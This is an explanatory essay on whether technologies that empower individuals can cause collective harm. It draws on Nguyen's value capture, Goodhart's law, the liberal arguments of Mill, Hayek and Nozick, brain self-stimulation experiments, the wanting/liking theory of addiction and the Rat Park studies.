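# Can individually empowering technology produce collectively harmful goal pursuit?

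## The question and the terms it needs

An empowering technology lets a person do more to pursue goals they choose. Cars are one example, and fitness trackers, which count the wearer's steps and show the total as a score, are another. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who both wore trackers. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it added too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's step goal. The trackers helped them get the extra steps they wanted, but Nguyen guesses that neither of them ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

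That anecdote about a disappointing holiday is second-hand, and nobody came to serious harm, but it raises a general question. If a technology gives every member of a large population more power to pursue their own goals, and nobody forces a goal on anybody, can that population still come to harm? People might aim at poor stand-ins for what they care about, as John and Shelley seem to have done, or one person's success might leave others worse off. Both worries are at odds with a liberal tradition, from John Stuart Mill in 1859 through Friedrich Hayek to Robert Nozick in 1974, whose defenders saw the individual's freedom to choose as a protection in its own right.

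### Proxies and wireheading

A proxy is a measurable or felt stand-in that someone pursues in place of what they care about. Step counts stand in for health, exam marks for learning, and the feeling of pleasure for a life going well. Using a proxy can be reasonable. Nguyen imagines wanting to be healthy and fit, meaning roughly that he wants to feel good in his body and lose the clumsiness from too many hours at a laptop. That goal is too vague to act on in a busy week, so he counts steps instead. After a few months he asks whether the steps have made him happier or less clumsy, and he keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly.

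Nguyen contrasts this controlled use with what he calls value capture, which has three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings supply an explicit version of those values, usually a simplified or numerical one; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes the last step as "the simplified version takes over". People may not report this change, so asking them what they value will miss some cases. For example, an academic can sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding while judging every article she writes by its citations.

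A poorly specified objective is a goal that someone states or pursues in a form that leaves out part of what they value, so that more success at it can make things worse. For example, a daily step target doesn't count time at the opera or damage to the walker's knees. Nguyen mentions people who keep chasing step counts after the walking has begun to hurt them.

Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the proxy is pleasure itself. It means using a tool to produce reward or pleasure directly, for example by electrically stimulating the brain, without the activities that normally bring it. The word comes from science fiction of the late 1960s, which drew on such experiments, begun with rats in the 1950s.

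### Goodhart's law

When people pursue a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what it measured. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

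An invented example shows why the strength of the tool matters. A woman has ten hours to divide between pleasure and everything else she cares about. If she spends *p* hours on pleasure, the true value of her time is √*p* + √(10 − *p*). The square roots mean that each extra hour of either kind adds less than the last, so the best division is five hours for each, which gives a value of about 4.47.

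Suppose she judges how well things are going by pleasure alone. She could have learned this mistake from experience. When she had one hour of pleasure and nine of everything else, the value was 4.00, and each hour she moved to pleasure made her life better until the split was even. Within that range, more pleasure did mean a better life. Then, at the even split, she acquires a tool. A weak tool moves two more hours to pleasure and lowers the value to 4.38, a loss of 2 per cent, which she might never notice. A strong tool moves all five remaining hours and lowers the value to 3.16, a loss of 29 per cent. By her own measure the strong tool is a great success, because it has doubled her pleasure.

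| Hours of pleasure | Hours of everything else | True value | Loss from the latest hour moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.84 |

She makes the same mistake in every row, and only her power to act on it grows. The last hour does more harm than the previous four combined, because it takes away all that was left of everything else.

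Proxies can fail in other ways too. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought on by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They separate four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The coach gets less talent than the heights promised, though still more than a random draw would bring.
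- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The ten-hour example belongs here.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure and so cuts its link to the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the measure and teaches nobody anything. Wireheading looks much like this, since the current raises the feeling and does nothing for the friendships or achievements that used to produce it.
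- **Adversarial.** Other people with other goals exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may be legend, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant also hold that these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy. This warning is right, but it has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and represents harder optimisation by considering only cases where the proxy exceeds an increasingly high threshold. Depending on the discrepancy, the expected value of the goal may rise to its maximum, fall to its minimum, or stay somewhere between the two. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising harder still helps if extreme values of the goal are more likely than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become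 relatively more likely, optimising harder becomes useless and then harmful. Showing that a powerful tool will hurt its users therefore requires evidence about the proxy as well as the tool's power.

### Three ways harm becomes collective

John and Shelley lost some evenings at the opera. A larger case of Nguyen's shows how a whole population might lose something. It concerns the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*, and he relies on a study of it by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. A published ranking is a simple technology, but it lets any applicant compare every school at a glance.

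Many people can make the same mistake about what is good for them. Before the ranking existed, applicants read about law schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools focused on academic research, others on corporate practice or social activism, so choosing among them made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the ranking appeared, most applicants chose mainly by rank. Some had a sound reason, because employers look at rank too, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank directly. If some of these students ended up at schools that suited them badly, the total harm is the sum of many private harms, but it is collective because one list pushed thousands of people in the same direction.

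Each person can also succeed in a way that harms others. Economists call this an externality, meaning an effect, good or bad, on someone who did not make the choice. When someone drives to work, for example, the neighbours breathe the exhaust. In the law school case, most schools gave up their distinctive missions to protect their rank. Some of those missions had been to support poorly served local communities, which had no part in the decision.

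Or each person may do the best they can, given what the others do, and all end up worse off. In a collective trap, each does best by taking part, given that others do, though many would prefer that nobody could. A law school that kept to an unusual mission dropped in the ranking, and its donations and student interest then fell steeply. A dean who thought the ranking worthless still had to chase it because the other schools did. If most deans would have preferred that no ranking existed, they were in a collective trap.

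These forms of harm can occur together, as they seem to have done here, but they call for different remedies. Better information might help the applicant who has mistaken rank for fit. It does not reduce the exhaust, since the driver may know about the fumes and still need to get to work. Nor would it have helped the deans, who already understood their position but could not change it alone.

### Autonomy as a safeguard

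Autonomy means governing one's own life. The word covers both freedom from interference and self-mastery, and a person can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver who is free from interference because nobody blocks her road or gives her orders. But she is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to the tobacconist before it closes. She knows the detour will probably make her miss an appointment she cares about, and she wishes she didn't have the craving, so she is not acting on a desire she endorses on reflection. In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin called freedom from interference negative liberty and self-mastery positive liberty.

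Harry Frankfurt made the idea of endorsement more precise in a 1971 paper, which Pomona College course notes explain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt distinguishes three kinds of addict. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act, so he takes the drug against his own will. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, so in Frankfurt's terms his will is not free. But he still takes it "freely and of his own free will", because he wants the craving to move him.

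Endorsement is an unreliable test, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression can shape a person's reflective judgements as easily as their desires, and that if each judgement needs another to certify it, the checking never ends. John Christman instead asks whether the person formed the desire while aware of real alternatives, and without deceit or indoctrination. Berlin worried that once rulers distinguish people's "real" selves from the selves that speak and vote, they can coerce people and call it liberation. So showing that people are pursuing the wrong goals is not enough to show that anyone should stop them.

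It is hard to say whether John and Shelley lost any autonomy, since nobody interfered with them. Nguyen says he is undecided about the general case, because many people buy trackers to get help with a weak will. He gave up an earlier version of his argument that rested on autonomy, and now objects that a ready-made value isn't tailored to the particular person who adopts it.

Defenders of individual choice make three claims for autonomy as a safeguard:

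- **The best-judge argument:** people know and care about their own good more than anyone who might choose for them.
- **The diversity argument:** when people choose different goals, nobody imposes a single mistaken goal on everyone.
- **The exit argument:** people who are free to stop or leave will correct their mistakes.

Exit worked for Nguyen himself. He took up rock climbing, made advancing up the standard difficulty scale his goal, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs instead and came home from his trips restored. The law school applicants are a problem for the diversity argument, because they converged without coercion even though many different goals were available to them. All three arguments concern the chooser's own good, so even if they all hold, people's choices can still harm others, as exhaust harms the neighbours who breathe it.

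### Disagreement about harm

A contented wirehead stimulates his own brain for pleasure all day, could stop if he liked, and is glad to have the desire that keeps him at it. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, thinks this life is going extremely well. For the hedonist, the formula in the ten-hour example is wrong, because value is the number of hours of pleasure, which rises from five to seven to ten as the tool gets stronger. A critic who thinks that friendship, knowledge or achievement also count will say that the man has lost most of what makes a life good, however he feels about it. His testimony cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that he is content. Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on request, is the best-known attempt to settle it by other means.

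This dispute matters most when people may be mistaken about their own good. It matters less when the harm falls on other people, since a hedonist also counts damage to a neighbour's lungs as a harm. It matters least in a collective trap, because the participants themselves would prefer to escape it.

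## 1859 to 1974: why self-chosen goals were thought safe

Mill, Hayek and Nozick argued that people who choose their own goals do better over time than people whose goals someone else sets, though they did not claim that people choose well. The best-judge argument is mainly Mill's, Mill and then Hayek made the diversity argument, and Nozick built a political order around exit, the freedom to leave a community. All three arguments compare choosing for oneself with being ruled by someone else's choices, so they depend on facts about the choosers and the rulers that a new technology can change.

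### The harm principle and the best judge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule known as the harm principle. Others may argue with him, warn him or plead with him, but they may never force him for his own good. Mill applied the principle to public opinion as well as to law because he thought social pressure could be harder to escape than legal punishment.

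He refused to rest this on a natural right to liberty. For him utility settled every ethical question, provided that it meant the lasting interests of people who can learn and improve. He therefore had to show that liberty has better results than compulsion, and in his fourth chapter Mill gives three premises for thinking so:

- Nobody has as much at stake in a person's life as that person. Close attachments aside, another individual's interest in it is trifling by comparison, and society's interest is small and indirect.
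- The most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can.
- Society has to act on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even when they are true, officials who see a case only from outside may misapply them.

Mill concludes that the mistakes people make when they ignore advice do less damage than letting others constrain them for their own good. His first two premises are not enough to establish this, because a gambler can care intensely about his own life and know exactly how he feels, and still be wrong about the odds. Mill also needs the third premise, that the people who would correct the gambler are likely to do worse.

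In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives another argument for letting people choose, which doesn't depend on their choosing well. People develop judgement, foresight and self-control only by using them, so someone guided safely through life by others would be a lesser human being. This is a reason to value choice even when people choose badly, but it doesn't protect them from bad choices.

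Mill excluded children from this liberty, since others must protect them from their own actions. He also excluded "backward states of society", where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. This exception suited the British Empire, for which he had worked. Finally, he denied that liberty includes doing as one likes when acting for someone else, as he thought fathers of his day assumed they could with their children.

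Mill's most revealing limit on free choice is his refusal to enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. He would leave voluntary choices alone partly because a choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. A free labourer provides that evidence by staying in a job he could leave, but a slave cannot leave, so Mill would not enforce the contract. The best-judge argument therefore already contains some of the exit argument, since Mill takes a choice as evidence of a person's good only while that person can still revise it.

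### Self-harm that reaches other people

Mill set out the obvious objection at length. Nobody is isolated, so a man who ruins himself also hurts his dependants, sets a bad example and may become a burden on everyone. People have also gambled and drunk to excess for as long as anyone can remember, so a society might reasonably say that these are not new experiments in living and that it has seen the results.

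Part of Mill's answer is that society may intervene when self-harm breaks a definite duty to particular people. A man who drinks away the money he owes wrongs his creditors, but he would wrong them equally by putting it into a sound investment. Mill writes that nobody should be punished merely for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

The remaining harm breaks no particular duty and visibly hurts no particular person except the agent. Mill calls it an inconvenience that society can bear for the sake of freedom. He adds that society had each person's whole childhood to teach them prudence, and that a ruined man is usually a warning to others. But the argument he calls the strongest is that the majority is a poor judge of private conduct. When it makes rules about duties to others, it is judging its own interests, which it understands fairly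 well, but rules about private conduct require it to judge other people's interests, and it often consults only its own distaste.

Mill's confidence that society can bear the leftover harm rests on a guess about its size, and in a large population many small effects can add up. He accepted this in the case of births. In an overpopulated country, he argued, having more than a very small number of children lowers wages for everyone who lives by their labour, so a state that forbids couples to marry until they can support a family does not violate liberty. No single birth would noticeably lower anyone's wage. But he did not think every loss to others justifies interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination benefits from the losers' disappointment, and Mill thought society should intervene in such contests only against force, fraud or treachery. The harm principle therefore allows action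 against collective harm, but someone still has to decide which losses count.

### Many choosers or one

The diversity argument begins with Mill's "experiments of living". Mill says customs record what earlier people learned, but their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit a given person. So someone has to try other ways of living, and everyone else can see how those turn out. Mill expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice. He thought the rest of society would gain by copying those few, and that government should collect and share the results.

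In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why one central chooser could not do the work of many individual ones. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next month. To send such knowledge to a planning office, people would have to turn it into statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Hayek saw the same problem with goals, because only the individuals concerned know how much each of their goals matters to them.

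Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) applies this to planning by experts. People may agree to have a plan without agreeing on its purpose, like a group that commits to travelling together before choosing a destination. Parliament cannot settle thousands of conflicting ends by majority vote, so it hands the work to experts, who, even if they are honest and able, have to rank other people's needs by their own preferences.

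An invented example separates two possible effects of diversity. Suppose 1,000 people each choose a way of life, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of choosing badly. A planner who chose one way of life for all of them would have only a 20 per cent chance of error. In a third arrangement, the 1,000 people are free to choose but all copy the same fashion, which has a 30 per cent chance of being bad.

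| Who chooses | Average number who live badly | Chance that all 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 300 | practically none |
| One planner for everyone | 200 | 20 per cent |
| Each person, copying one fashion | 300 | 30 per cent |

On average, the planner does better than the separate choosers. But the separate choosers are protected against total failure, and about 700 of them succeed in ways the others can study and imitate. If everyone copies one fashion, they lose both advantages, even though no one coerced them.

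In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), which the Foundation for Economic Education published, Hayek bases his case for liberty on everyone's ignorance, including that of the wisest. He admits that free experiments risk "serious failure or relapse even for the majority" and offer only a high probability of gain on balance. He extends the argument from means to ends, since new goals start with a few people and may become the goals of most. But he also says that the goals of successful groups tend to spread through society, and that bad values eventually lose out because the groups that hold them decline. This selection favours whatever helps a group to last, which may not be what makes its members' lives go well. It also reduces variety as the successful groups' goals spread.

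In the same essay he says there would be little case for liberty if people knew everything, including their own future wants. He overstates this, according to the economics website Econlib (2017), because a strong case for freedom would remain even with full knowledge. If so, freedom can be worth having for reasons unrelated to safety, and evidence that free people sometimes harm themselves would not weaken those reasons.

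### The right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. In most of the book, he argued from individual rights. In the last part, he considered what the best possible society would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this part as a "utopian route" to the same state.

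Nozick argues that no single community could be best for everyone, because people differ too much. He asks the reader to design one way of life that would be ideal for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner. He proposes instead "a society in which utopian experimentation can be tried" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). It would have many voluntary communities under one minimal state, which he calls a "meta-utopia". Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reads this part of the book as an attempt to show that the minimal state is inspiring as well as legitimate.

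Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone may imagine a world and its inhabitants into existence, and every inhabitant may leave to imagine another. If one person creates a world in which everyone else serves him, the others will leave and create one without him. An association is stable when none of its members would rather leave for another that would itself last. The study guide SuperSummary notes that people may stay for company and shared life, not only for money. Nozick calls a place that forbids some of its inhabitants to leave an "east-berlin".

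Communities inside the framework may be as strict as their members like, even banning private property or alcohol, provided that people join voluntarily and can leave. But a community's stability shows only that its members prefer staying to the alternatives they know about. A community of contented wireheads would be stable, even though Nozick uses the experience machine in the same book to argue against caring only about how life feels.

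He also saw that real communities differ from imagined ones. They affect their neighbours, finding out about the alternatives takes effort, and some communities may keep members ignorant of other ways to live. He says children must somehow learn what else the world offers.

### Four conditions

The best-judge argument holds only if people's wants are reasonably informed and stable. Mill would let a bystander seize a man who is about to step on to an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill allows only a warning, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Unstable wants are a harder problem for the argument. Suppose a gambler decides at noon to stop at £50 and at midnight bets £500. Both decisions are his, so trusting the person who knows him best does not settle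 which one to respect. Economists later called one source of such reversals present bias.

All three arguments also assume that the costs fall mainly on the chooser. Someone who takes leftover antibiotics for a cold may know his own symptoms and preferences well, but that knowledge doesn't protect a stranger who later catches a resistant infection, and the stranger can't correct the mistake by leaving.

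The diversity argument works only if people's choices really differ. A thousand investors with separate accounts may all lose their savings on the same day if they read the same newsletter. Mill feared this sameness in his own time, complaining that people "like in crowds" and choose only among things commonly done. He adopted the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that human development needs a "variety of situations" as well as freedom.

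Finally, people must remain able to leave in practice. A woman who joins a commune at 20 and gives it her savings may have no work history or friends outside it at 45. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but it would be far harder than in her first year, and she may judge the outside world by standards the commune taught her. Her staying is therefore weaker evidence that the life suits her, and even if she could leave easily, she would not get the 25 years back.

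Other people may have reasons to undermine these conditions. Mill observed that sellers of alcohol profit from excess, and he called their interest in promoting it "a real evil". He thought this interest justified restrictions on sellers that would otherwise infringe liberty. He could not decide whether the law should shut gambling-houses while leaving gamblers alone. His argument against interference compares the individual with the state and leaves out a third party, the seller who studies how to encourage excess.

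### Raz, Conly and the liberal reply

Joseph Raz later challenged these arguments in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He valued autonomy highly but denied that freedom from interference is enough to secure it. A person also needs adequate mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and a decent range of options. Raz imagines two people who do not lead autonomous lives. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can choose only when to eat, sleep or scratch himself. A fierce animal hunts a woman on a small island, so every choice she makes is about survival.

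Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. This makes him a perfectionist, someone who thinks governments may promote good ways of life, for example by subsidising worthwhile options and discouraging empty ones. But he opposed criminal punishment for harmless immorality, because prison takes away autonomy in every part of life. His view also reveals a collective risk that the best-judge argument leaves out, which is that many options exist only because other people take part in them. If most of a city's opera-goers switch to some easier pleasure and the opera house closes, those who never switched lose the option too.

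Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercion more directly. She draws on psychological research to argue that competent adults predictably misjudge risks and choose means that defeat their own ends. For example, she would ban cigarettes because smoking undermines a smoker's own goal of a long life. Unlike Raz, she does not want the state to decide which ends are worthwhile. She supports a coercive law only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is more efficient than the alternatives.

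Russell Blackford writes in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy* that paternalism towards children or people with severe dementia is widely accepted, but that it stings when applied to people who can manage their own affairs. Conly disagrees, replying in effect that general competence doesn't prevent systematic error about cigarettes or savings.

Liberals answer that legislators also have biases and interests. Mill thought that much of a country's morality comes from the interests of its ruling class. Hayek argued that planners impose their own priorities even when they mean well. A mistaken ban also covers everyone, including the people whose experience might have revealed the mistake. The Spectator (1944) reported that Hayek wanted governments to put up signposts rather than dictate which road people take.

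The reply is strongest where people's goals differ and outsiders know little about them. It is weaker against a seat-belt law, since few people have a goal that wearing a seat belt would prevent. Mill also accepted some measures between a signpost and a ban, such as compulsory warning labels on poisons. He opposed taxing alcohol merely to deter drinkers, but he approved of taxing it up to the point that raised the most revenue, since the state had to tax something.

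The reply also assumes that a law overrules what people want for themselves, but Mill had already described a case where it need not. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he supposed that factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, for nearly the same pay. Any worker who left after nine hours while the others stayed would lose his job or a tenth of his wages, so each would keep working ten. A law limiting the day to nine hours would carry out the workers' own judgement, which none of them could act on separately.

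## 1954 to 2011: pleasure on demand and the theory of addiction

Mill took a free choice as evidence of what is good for the person choosing. From 1954 onwards, experiments with electrodes gave reasons to doubt this. Rats, and later a few patients, pressed a button thousands of times to stimulate their own brains, and some may not have enjoyed it. Philosophers and economists have since disagreed about how far an addict's choices show what the addict values. Surveys complicate this question further, because most people who try alcohol, cannabis or cocaine never become dependent, and most of those who do eventually stop.

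### Rats that worked for current

The psychologist James Olds noticed the effect at McGill University in Montreal. He had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, according to his own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. He put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second pulses of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2024).

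Olds then worked with Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, to test whether rats would work for the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports that rats kept pressing a lever when all they got for it was a brief pulse to the septal area, near the middle of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they pressed at rates comparable to those for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

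*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports results from the experiments that followed. The pedal stood in front of the box's only opening, so rats that got no current still stepped on it while looking out, about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When each press delivered up to half a second of rewarding current, rats pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the most effective site. In one early experiment with electrodes at 76 points in different parts of the brain, rats sought the current at 36 points, avoided it at 11 and showed no clear response at the rest.

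Olds considered whether the pressing was just a compulsion caused by confinement in a small box. To test this, he made hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current yet on the day of each of these runs, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with more pain than rats running for food after a 24-hour fast.

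One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But this depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24. So the popular image of a rat that never has enough fits only some electrode sites.

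In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy tested whether rats would give up food. They gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger, spent so much of the session on the current that they starved. The short session matters because it made the rats choose between the two in a limited time. When Valenstein and Beer (1964) left both food and stimulation available around the clock, their rats pressed a great deal but still ate and slept.

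### Patients with a button

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, gave some of his patients control of their own electrodes. In 1963 he described two of them in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. One had narcolepsy and used his button to stay awake. The other pressed most often at a site that irritated him, because the current made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, though he never quite did. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, which experiments on rats could not have shown because rats cannot report why they press.

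A later patient of Heath's, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man who had often been in hospital with suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes how Heath used the stimulation in 1972 to try to make him heterosexual, and calls the study infamous. B-19 pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, said it gave him feelings of pleasure and warmth, and protested when Heath's staff took the device away. His reports are hard to interpret because he was very unhappy and the experiment was designed to change his sexuality.

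*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most detailed case. Surgeons had put an electrode into a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also gave her erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75 per cent of full power and added short bursts at the maximum. She never reached orgasm this way. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing properly, and the finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She also tampered with the device to get more current.

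The stimulation also harmed her in other ways that she could feel. Portenoy and colleagues found that while the current was on, she had weakness and loss of sensation on the left side of her body, and her verbal abilities deteriorated. She also had episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and later had anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

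These cases show that compulsive self-stimulation can happen in people, but they cannot show how common it would be, because all the patients were ill before they got the electrodes and doctors tend to write up surprising cases.

### Wanting and liking

For decades, many neuroscientists assumed that a rat pressing a pedal 7,000 times an hour was feeling great pleasure, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge came to believe that dopamine makes animals want rewards without making them enjoy the rewards more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts this history.

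They use "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, or towards something that signals one, which can operate without any conscious desire. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. They needed a measure of liking that did not depend on what animals worked for, so they used facial expressions. Both human babies and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

In one experiment, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing rewards. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. In the reverse experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their expressions of pleasure.

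Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this difference. They argue that in some vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more reactive, and that the change lasts for months or years after they stop. The sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner then sets off a burst of wanting, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. In one study they cite, people who developed an alcohol disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

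An animal can also want something that gives it no pleasure. Experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, in rats whenever they encountered a metal rod that gave them a mildly painful shock. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away, but the stimulated rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

The clearest evidence in people comes from Parkinson's disease. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-Dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, but do not seem to like it any more than other patients do.

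Some critics of the theory think withdrawal and distress drive addiction, while others put more weight on habit or on damage to self-control. Researchers also dispute whether the theory covers heroin and similar drugs, since some doubt that opioid use depends on dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that it does, but acknowledge that this is controversial. The narrower claim that wanting and liking can occur separately is better supported than the claim that their separation explains most addiction.

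That narrower claim is already a problem for the best-judge argument. If a woman buys the same novelist's books every year, we can reasonably conclude that she enjoys them. But if she returns to a slot machine every night, she may be enjoying herself or only responding to its lights, and her choices alone don't show which. Her own report is better evidence, but people can be wrong even about what they are choosing. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users had two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and one for salt water. They said both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

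It also matters for judging wireheading, because even a hedonist, who approves of the contented wirehead, has no reason to approve of someone who cannot stop pressing a button that gives him little pleasure. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the brain circuits that generate liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust. If so, it may be easier to build a device that people want to keep using than one that makes them happy. Nozick's experience machine and most forecasts of mass wireheading assume that the device makes people happy.

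### Rat Park

The Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander suspected that much of the drug taking in such experiments occurred because the rats were alone in small cages with little to do except press the lever. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues built a larger enclosure called Rat Park. Gage and Sumnall, in *Rat Park*, describe it as 8.8 square metres, with sawdust, boxes, a climbing pole and plenty of other rats. The rats could drink a morphine solution but had no electrodes, so the studies bear on Olds's results only by analogy.

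The first study, published in 1978, had 22 rats in the Rat Park enclosure and ten in isolated cages. For 57 days they had only morphine solution to drink, apart from four days when they could choose water instead. In that period the Rat Park rats drank more morphine than the isolated rats, about 18.6 milligrams each against 13.3. When the experimenters later let them choose between morphine and water at intervals, the isolated rats drank more morphine. Contrary to the popular version of the story, the Rat Park rats did not refuse the drug altogether.

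The study had serious weaknesses, too. The heaviest consumers were the isolated females, and by the end only two of them were alive. The experimenters weighed the bottles on the isolated cages but counted drops in Rat Park, so a leaking bottle on a cage could be mistaken for drinking. In a second study, with rats that had never had morphine, the two groups differed only when the solution was very sweet and contained little of the drug.

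In 1996 Petrie repeated the second study and measured drinking in the same way for both groups. His colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's had, but his isolated rats drank much less than Alexander's. Petrie suggested that the strain of rat had changed in the meantime. *Have we reproduced Rat Park?* (Khoo, 2020) concludes that nobody has successfully replicated the original studies directly, but that many other experiments support the general idea that company and stimulating surroundings reduce opioid use in rats.

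The best later experiments made animals choose between a drug and something else. *From concepts to treatment*, a dialogue between an animal researcher and a clinician, reports that alternatives such as food, sweet water or company reduced or even stopped animals' use of cocaine, heroin, nicotine, alcohol and methamphetamine. *Preventing Substance Abuse in Adolescents* describes an experiment in which rats could either open a door to another rat or get methamphetamine. They chose the other rat more than 90 per cent of the time, even after three weeks on the drug.

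But company does not always help. In *The effect of adolescent social isolation on vulnerability for methamphetamine addiction behaviours*, female rats took similar amounts of methamphetamine whether they had grown up alone or in groups. In *An automated group-housed oral fentanyl self-administration method in mice*, mice that lived together still preferred fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and took more of it over time. This may be because these mice could have both the drug and their companions, whereas the rats at the door had to give up one to get the other.

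So isolation explains some of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats chose the current over food they needed to stay alive. Nobody knows whether they would have given up the current for company. The findings suggest that people benefit more from being free to stop when they have something good to do instead.

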